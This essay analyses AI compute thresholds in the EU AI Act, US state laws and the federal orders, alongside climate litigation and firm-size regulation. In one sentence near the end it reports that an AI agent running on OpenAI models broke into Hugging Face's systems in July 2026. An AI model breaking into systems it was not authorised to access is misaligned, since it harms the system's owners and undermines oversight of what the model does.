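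Some judges avoid choosing a number by ordering the defendant to produce one. In 2024, in a case brought by a group of older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must set carbon budgets and interim targets, but it did not prescribe their size. Dietz and colleagues propose that a court could similarly require a company to draw up its own emissions path, using a credible method and a stated temperature goal.

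A French court has come close to applying a global figure to one company. On 25 June 2026 the Paris Judicial Court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies under a 2017 law that obliges large companies to publish a "vigilance plan" for the risks they create. According to Inside Climate News' *French Oil Major Failed to Fulfill ‘Vigilance’ Duty on Climate*, campaign groups and the city of Paris had demanded that the company follow an emissions path compatible with 1.5°C. The court did not grant this demand, and Verfassungsblog's *Mapping the Future* (2026) notes that the judgment does not order the company to stop drilling, reduce production or adopt the International Energy Agency's net zero pathway.

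The judges found TotalEnergies' plan incomplete because it left out scope 3 emissions. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports that the company has six months to add these emissions to its risk map, along with appropriate measures to prevent or reduce them. TotalEnergies has appealed.

Campaigners are adapting to the difficulty of proving a percentage. The law firm Loyens & Loeff sees a new case against Shell as part of a wider trend in which claimants ask for specific conduct instead of a general result. This avoids the dispute about ranges. It may also make an order more likely to have an effect, since a court can choose conduct that competitors are less likely to replace.

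An order to write a plan may only postpone the question of how much to cut. The judges in Paris will eventually have to decide whether the measures TotalEnergies adds are "appropriate", which will be difficult without some idea of how large a cut is enough. The court is due to check on 21 January 2027 whether the plan includes the new measures, according to a press release from the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026).

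## Choosing a compute threshold for AI models

The judges in the Shell case disagreed about how to apply the 45%, but it was clear that the number came from a set of scenarios in an IPCC report. The two best-known thresholds in AI rules, the EU's 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 FLOP in the revoked US executive order, originated differently. SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, also used 10^26.

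### Why regulators count operations

Lawmakers wanted to identify AI models that might help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, preferably before release. Testing each model would be more direct, but tests require a trained model, and researchers were still debating how to do them. Developers can estimate training compute earlier because they have to reserve chips well in advance.

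The total is also a single number, which is harder to dispute than a word like "advanced". Companies that rent out chips could in principle confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. Large totals are expensive, so universities and small companies fall below a high threshold. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues give most of these reasons in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will normally end up with a weaker model, so it has little to gain from evasion.

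A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to capability. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Models with a lower loss also tend to do better on tests of ability, though Pistillo and colleagues mention occasional surprising leaps. Nobody has measured a scaling law for harm, so the link from ability to harm rests mostly on the argument that a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it and that more people will rely on it.

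### Working out a model's total

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable strengths of the network's connections) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

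Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The same model would have stayed below the EU's threshold if it had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and it would have needed about 41 trillion to reach the American one.

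If a developer doesn't publish these figures, one can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reached, and the training time.

When outsiders know neither the data nor the hardware, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, infers a model's training compute from its test scores. It tried this method on models whose compute it knew and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size hardly matters for xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26, far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but it can change whether a model near the threshold is counted as above it. Inflection reported that its 2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25, which would put Inflection's model at 8.4 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Epoch AI counted the model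 as above the threshold anyway, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used 10^25.

### What the drafters said

Both numbers are among the round figures that people proposed in 2023, several of which Pistillo and colleagues collect. In April, Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, suggested to US senators that developers report any training run above 10^27 operations. In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a threshold slightly above GPT-4, then the most capable model. The same month, a group of researchers wrote that one "simple approach" would be to treat a model as potentially dangerous above some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the EU deal, quotes that passage.

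The executive order adopted 10^26 three months later. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 news story, reports that drafters of such rules saw them as an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from the next generation. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote that he wanted the threshold to exclude models that evidence showed could not cause critical harm, and that people had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities. Wiener and the executive order both treated the number as temporary.

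The EU's negotiators wanted to include existing models. Gulf News reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that they meant to address concerns about models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, they discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 and settled on 10^25. At a press conference after the deal, the European Commission explained that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. Reportedly, nobody had discussed whether it covered existing models. This is hard to reconcile with the account of the negotiations, unless the officials preferred not to name companies.

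The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* later explained that the threshold is there "to capture the most advanced models". The law likewise defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Google (2023) argued during the drafting that thresholds based on compute were unsuitable. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, welcomed the duties but thought the 10^25 threshold was too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it.

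### A distance from the largest models

Both thresholds reflect the size of the largest models of 2023 rather than a model of harm. The EU's is about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the American one is about five times it. The EU's second, lower threshold, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, also follows existing practice. The Commission first proposed 10^22 and raised it to 10^23 after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, which describes the higher figure as typical of models trained on large amounts of data.

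In climate policy, people chose a temperature limit by judgement, then used models to calculate carbon budgets and net zero dates from it. The AI thresholds are more like the 2°C limit than the 2050 net zero date. Nordhaus wanted to stay within the range of past climates, and Wiener set his threshold above the models that people had already tested. Being more careful outside the range of experience is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that danger begins at the threshold.

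To calculate a compute threshold as climate researchers calculate a budget, one would first choose an acceptable risk p, say a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps someone to carry out a mass killing. The threshold would be the largest C for which

P(harm | C) ≤ p

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the risk from models at different levels of compute is highly uncertain, so nobody can draw the curve relating compute to risk with any confidence. The curve would also shift over time, because each training operation yields more capability every year as developers find better ways to train. By contrast, a carbon budget can cover decades because a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2040 will cause about as much warming as one emitted in 2020.

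The AI thresholds depended on fewer assumptions that could be left out of the law, and the main one was the date. In December 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was roughly as large as the largest models, but it would have used only about 2% as much compute as Grok-3 did little more than a year later. The presumption that a model of that size matches the most advanced models has become much harder to believe, though such a model may still be dangerous.

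### The cost of reaching each threshold

Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted both thresholds into money in early 2024. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he had some idea of what training costs. His calculation is

cost = C / (speed × share of speed used × 3,600) × price per chip-hour × 1.5

The speed is in operations per second, and the final 1.5 allows for bugs and failed runs. Clark assumed Nvidia's H100 chip, with a speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 40% efficiency and a rent of $2 an hour.

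Nvidia's later B200 is about 2.25 times as fast at the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose that it rents for $4 an hour and that Clark's other assumptions still hold:

| Threshold | Early 2024, H100 at $2 an hour | Now, B200 at an assumed $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $10.4 million | about $9 million |
| 10^26 | $104 million | about $93 million |

A rent of $3 would lower the cost of reaching 10^25 to about $7 million, and a rent of $5 would raise it to nearly $12 million, so the dollar cost has probably changed little. Clark's method is also consistent with one developer's figure. Anthropic's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and the method gives $37 million for Epoch AI's estimate of that model's compute, 3.6 × 10^25. The Commission's estimate for reaching 10^25 is somewhat higher, at tens of millions of euros.

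SB 1047 applied only to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. At Clark's prices, the cost condition would have excluded almost no models above the compute threshold. As computation became cheaper, it would have exempted models that passed 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million.

Developers' budgets have changed much more than prices. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run with a fixed cost takes up one-sixteenth as large a share of the compute budget after two years.

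### How many models pass the thresholds

Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and models than it expected. In December 2023, Hacker counted perhaps four models that had used at least 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 that probably had, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 came from a dozen developers, including France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

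Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models up to 2028. They started from the world's total AI computation and assumed that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a weighting they call subjective. They also assumed that developers use 40% of the total for training models they release, falling to 30% from 2027, and the rest for running models, experiments and other work.

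Kumar and Manning divided training compute among models of different sizes as it was divided in 2017–2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They assigned the largest model between 5 and 50% of each year's training compute, then drew the other models at random until all of it was allocated.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run of each year. The size of that run depends on how much a developer invests in chips, how many operations a dollar buys and how long the training lasts. In the median scenario, it grows 4.6-fold a year, while the number of notable models released each year grows by 18%. The paper uses past data to estimate how much smaller the other training runs are than the largest.

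| Threshold | Date | Median forecast | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals. Epoch AI's ranges run from a conservative scenario, in which the largest computing cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, to an aggressive scenario, in which it costs about $1 trillion.

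The two forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's median grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 118 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range. But both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as with climate scenarios from several versions of one model. The database tends to include models that are famous, expensive or widely used. Both counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, especially for models far below the largest.

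The number of models above a compute threshold can also differ from the number that create legal duties under the AI Act. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act doesn't cover models that nobody offers in the EU, while companies that modify someone else's model may bring more models under it.

Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025, with only two models estimated above 10^26, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. That is too early to test the forecast of 30 such models by the start of 2027, but one of the forecast's inputs can be checked. Kumar and Manning based the lower of their two growth estimates on the world's stock of AI computing power growing 2.25-fold a year, and in November 2026 Epoch AI reported growth of 2.6-fold over a year. The stock is therefore growing slightly faster than they assumed, but this does not show how much of it developers use for training.

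Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median estimate for this group stays at 14 to 16 a year until 2028, whereas the number above a fixed threshold rises faster every year. A threshold that moved with the largest run would therefore keep the regulator's workload steady. However, a model would leave oversight whenever a competitor trained a much bigger one, even though the older model would be no safer.

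### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm, and they want test results to determine which safeguards a model needs. They accept that tests track risk more closely, but tests come too late to serve as the initial filter.

Requiring some unnecessary testing and paperwork for a harmless model is a smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one, which possibly nobody would then examine. This favours a low threshold, as long as the regulator can handle the number of models above it. That number can grow quickly. Pistillo and colleagues note that only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, while more than 200 had done so by the time they wrote.

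There is also a legal argument for a plain number. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation, though it also says lawmakers should choose their metric carefully.

The executive order let developers train models above its compute threshold as long as they reported them, which some criticism overlooks. In a podcast that KSL quotes, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 FLOP. This would be a good objection to proposals to ban training above a set amount of compute.

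Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led a research division at the AI company Cohere, made a more serious criticism. In July 2024 she wrote that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and she saw no clear scientific support for using them as a proxy for risk. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

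Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the existing rules, which mostly use the compute threshold to trigger closer examination of a model. This is a fair answer to the charge that the rules confuse compute with risk. But the threshold still has to catch most of the dangerous models, and better training methods and computation after training both make this harder.

### Efficiency gains

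Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor g every year. After t years, a model trained with X operations is as capable as one that would originally have needed

X × g^t

If g, the factor by which training efficiency improves each year, is 2, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 matches one that would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, far below the EU's threshold. A regulator worried about that capability would have to lower the threshold every year.

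Heim and Koessler agree that this is a reason to lower thresholds, but expect the change to be gradual. They also give reasons to raise them. Research may show that models of a given size are harmless, and as computation gets cheaper, the rules begin to cover smaller companies. A single threshold can't easily address both concerns, because lowering it to follow capability covers many more models, and raising it to limit their number exempts more capable ones.

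In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. This supports the worry about any fixed threshold only indirectly, since the comparison doesn't include training compute and GLM-5.3 may well have been trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP.

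### Computation after training

Developers can also improve a trained model by fine-tuning it, giving it tools, or letting it reason at length and try many answers before choosing one. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the top of that range exceeds the American threshold.

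Adding the computation used in running a model to the total would not solve the problem. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a million tokens of reasoning by Llama 3.1 405B take about 8 × 10^17 operations. That is roughly a fifty-millionth of the computation used to train it, but it could still let the model solve a hard task it would otherwise fail.

Ansari points out that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the executive order's covers the computation a model performs during use. He suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but developers' capacity to use such methods is growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps,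 grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

So far, the leading reasoning models have probably passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 did, because they were likely built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which had already passed it. The smaller versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below it. Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for a first selection of models, as long as regulators don't rely on them alone.

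A model's risk also depends on how many people use it, which training compute does not measure directly. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told KSL that widely used products could do harm without coming under California's proposed rules. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold based on its capabilities or number of users. Heim and Koessler see a case for combining compute with the number of users, but a regulator can't count a model's users until the developer has released it.

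## What a compute threshold requires and how it is read

A developer that trains a model with more compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP may still sell it there, but takes on duties to test, report or publish. These duties differ from one rule to the next.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities, notice within two weeks, duties to manage risk | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
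| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement |
| EU guidelines | A modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute | Whoever modified the model takes on a provider's duties | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement |
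| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027, some duties a year later |
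| All three states | Also more than $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, plus yearly audits in Illinois | As above |
| US order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order of 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary early access for the government | In force |

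### How the EU's presumption works

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The current text of the rule, the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has them above 10^25 FLOP.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must estimate the total compute for a model before its main training run starts. If the estimate passes the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and the method behind it. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it exists. A developer with a lower estimate must keep counting compute, because any later training it does on the same model adds to the total.

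As a rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities counts. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps only the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it passes on to a smaller one (distillation). The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may really have used 1.17 × 10^25.

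Above the threshold, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Developers who release models under a free, open-source licence also lose their exemption from some documentation duties.

A developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to meet the duties.

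The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, and the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the presumption should become easier to rebut over time. A developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP today can point out that Grok-3 used almost 40 times as much in early 2025. If the Commission instead designates a model below the threshold, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

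### The two thresholds in the guidelines

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission added 10^23 FLOP as an "indicative criterion" to make the definition easier to apply, but allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose below 10^23 FLOP.

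Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model of Llama's size therefore takes on a provider's duties only if it can't determine or estimate the original figure.

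The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them has to be ready to go to court.

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safeguards and order a model off the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes technical talks with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where talks are not enough.

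The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models both above and below 10^25, so the best-known threshold has little to do with much of the early enforcement.

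### 10^26 in three American states

The three state laws all define a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. California's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train such a model. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's model therefore seems to be outside the law, even if the model it sells is as capable as the original.

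A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A smaller company's report need only cover basics such as the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and must publish a safety framework and follow it. A new company with billions in investment but few customers has only the lighter duties, however large its model is.

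New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by its computing costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment the governor signed in March 2026 replaced this definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Later violations can carry a penalty of $3 million.

Illinois has the same penalties, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. It is also the first state to require yearly audits by independent outsiders, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. The audits start in 2028.

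For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of that revenue. An EU fine of 3% of revenue would be fifteen times as large. In New York and Illinois, only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, so anyone else who thinks a developer has broken them can report it but can't sue under that law.

### The federal orders

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

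*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has no compute threshold. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether their model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

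Such a threshold tracks the risk more closely than a count of operations does, but outsiders can't check it. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, whereas under this order it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

### Is a model below the threshold safe?

In climate policy, people turned the median of a set of scenarios into a requirement within a few years. If AI rules follow the same pattern, people will come to treat compute thresholds as statements about safety. So far, most of the documented mistakes are about which models a rule covers, and explicit claims about safety are rarer. The examples are not a random sample, so they show that a mistake occurs but not how common it is.

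Little in the laws implies that a model below the threshold is safe. The EU can designate smaller models, a power it would not need if they were all harmless. California's legislature found that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and SB 53 encourages developers to report serious incidents with them. The 2023 federal order also set a lower biological threshold, which implies that some models below the general threshold could be dangerous.

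The legal vocabulary makes the mistake easier, though. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. Under that definition, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a catastrophic risk, whatever it can do, so the legislature must be using the phrase in its ordinary sense in its finding about models behind the frontier. The Commission's guidelines likewise refer to models "without systemic risk". A buyer who saw that phrase in a product description could easily take it for a test result, even if nobody had tested the model.

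Lawyers tend to write about legal duties rather than danger. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) says that not every company using AI "needs to worry about SB 315", which is advice about those duties. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) correctly notes that a model below 10^23 FLOP may still qualify as general-purpose.

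Some guidance misstates which models the EU rules cover. A note on the Illinois law, published by Mondaq, gives 10^25 FLOP as the EU's threshold for regulating general-purpose models. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP might conclude that it has no duties in Europe, although that is 50 times the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model.

Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok-3 is well above SB 53's threshold of 10^26. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model reaches the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above the current generation, so a reader would think that SB 53 covers nobody yet.

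The claim that courts, insurers or customers will treat a small model as safe is still a prediction. It is most likely to come true in courts. If judges take training compute into account, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* expects, a developer below the threshold will argue that the legislature saw no cause for concern. In California, the finding in SB 53 would be a good answer to that argument.

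### Is a model above it dangerous or forbidden?

There is more evidence that people take a model above the threshold to be dangerous, partly because the law encourages them to. Under a recital of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The guidelines state that models above 10^25 typically present systemic risks. Official texts therefore support inferring danger from size, but the developer may rebut that inference.

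People sometimes omit that the presumption can be rebutted. INNOQ's *Classification of GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* states in a plain-language summary that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This turns a presumption into a fixed rule, much as the 2050 date lost the qualifier "in model pathways". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* makes a similar mistake with the one-third rule, listing a third of 10^23 and a third of 10^25 as the general thresholds without saying that they apply only when the modifier doesn't know the original model's total training compute.

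When enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale" (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Her warning did not apply to every model above 10^25, because by 2026 many of them were no longer among the most advanced.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) compares a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine, which manufacturers can build into civilian or military aircraft. The comparison seems about right, since jet engines are risky but legal.

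The belief that the rules forbid large models is harder to document. One example is Ben Horowitz's question about a cancer cure, which treats the threshold as a ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to a real prohibition. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer does not have to show that the model is safe.

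The 2026 federal order rules out mandatory licensing under its framework, but lawyers disagree about its practical effect. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications", while Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that it is expressly voluntary. Both may be right, because a company that hopes for government contracts may not feel free to refuse. That pressure is a prediction, however, and does not change the order's legal status.

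Press reports can also imply a size threshold in a rule that has none. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains "covered frontier model" as a designation for the most powerful, "high-energy" models. The order tests models for hacking ability, so a model could qualify despite being small or fail to qualify despite being huge.

### Is a model safe if its developer meets the duties?

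Governments have mostly avoided equating compliance with safety. The clearest example is the Commission, which does not accept safeguards as a reason to declassify a model, so a developer that does everything the Act requires still has a model "with systemic risk". New York's duties add to a developer's other legal duties, so meeting them does not excuse the developer under other laws. American courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence.

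The titles of the Illinois "Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act" and the New York "Responsible AI Safety and Education Act" emphasise safety, but apart from the safety framework, most of the duties are to publish and report. California's official title, the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", is more accurate. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and published a governance framework to match the requirements of all three states. The endorsement and framework show that a large company now organises its safety work around these laws, but they are not a claim that compliance makes a model safe.

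Some rules let one set of duties substitute for another. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated certain developers as meeting one of its requirements if they agreed to be bound by the safety rules of the EU's code of practice. The Commission expects companies that sign the code to enjoy greater trust, and may reduce their fines to reflect commitments they have carried out. Buyers could plausibly start asking for a signature instead of test results, which would make compliance a substitute for evidence of safety. Similar things have happened with quality certificates in other industries.

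OpenAI had signed the code before an AI agent running on two of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the incident and lists the signatories. The incident shows that a signature is poor evidence of safety. It doesn't show that the duties fail when developers meet them, because a developer can sign the code without carrying it out.

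### What companies do near other thresholds

Companies also reveal how they read a threshold by what they do when they approach one. Economists have studied this for rules that begin at a given number of employees or amount of assets. They draw a smooth curve through the sizes of all firms and compare it with the number just below the threshold:

b = (n − n₀) / n₀

Here n is the number of firms just below the threshold and n₀ is the number the smooth curve predicts. If the curve predicts 200 firms and there are 300, then b is 0.5, meaning there are 50% more firms than predicted.

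In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found more than twice as many firms with 49 employees as with 50 in raw data from 1995 to 2007. Using an economic model, they estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for firms, and that they cost the economy 3.4% of GDP if wages could not easily fall, or 1.3% if they could.

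Some firms in that cluster may have more employees than they report. In a 2022 policy brief, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared firms' own headcounts with payroll records and concluded that many firms under-reported their workforce to stay below 50.

The effects of a threshold can be small. Italy applied stricter dismissal rules to firms with more than 15 employees. *Identifying the Effects of Firing Restrictions through Size-Contingent Differences in Regulation* (Schivardi and Torrini, 2008) found that firms near the threshold were about two percentage points less likely to grow, and that the average firm would have been less than 1% larger without it.

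Disclosure rules are a closer comparison with the state AI laws. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu) studies American rules that begin when a company's publicly traded shares reach a certain value. Companies clustered below several of these thresholds, and the paper uses this clustering to estimate that compliance costs a typical listed company about 4% of its market value. American banks also clustered below the asset thresholds of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao) uses that clustering to estimate the cost of regulation, and its estimate is substantial but well below the banks' own figures.

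A firm that stops at 49 employees does so to avoid a cost, not because it thinks a fiftieth would be dangerous. These studies support the prediction that some AI developers will try to stay below a threshold, but they are not evidence that anyone will mistake the threshold for a boundary between safe and unsafe.

### What carries over to AI developers

The incentive to stay below 10^26 depends on how far above it a developer would otherwise go. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a language model's loss falls with training compute roughly as

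L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Stopping at 10^26 operations raises a model's loss by about 1% if the developer had planned 1.2 × 10^26, and by about 8% if it had planned 5 × 10^26. An 8% increase is a serious handicap against competitors, so avoidance is most plausible for developers who would only just have passed the threshold.

Staying just below a threshold is also likely to be temporary. A French firm can stay at 49 employees for decades, but if frontier training compute doubles every six months, a developer that keeps its training compute constant for two years falls behind the frontier by a factor of 16. A leading developer is also very unlikely to keep its revenue below $500 million to avoid an audit.

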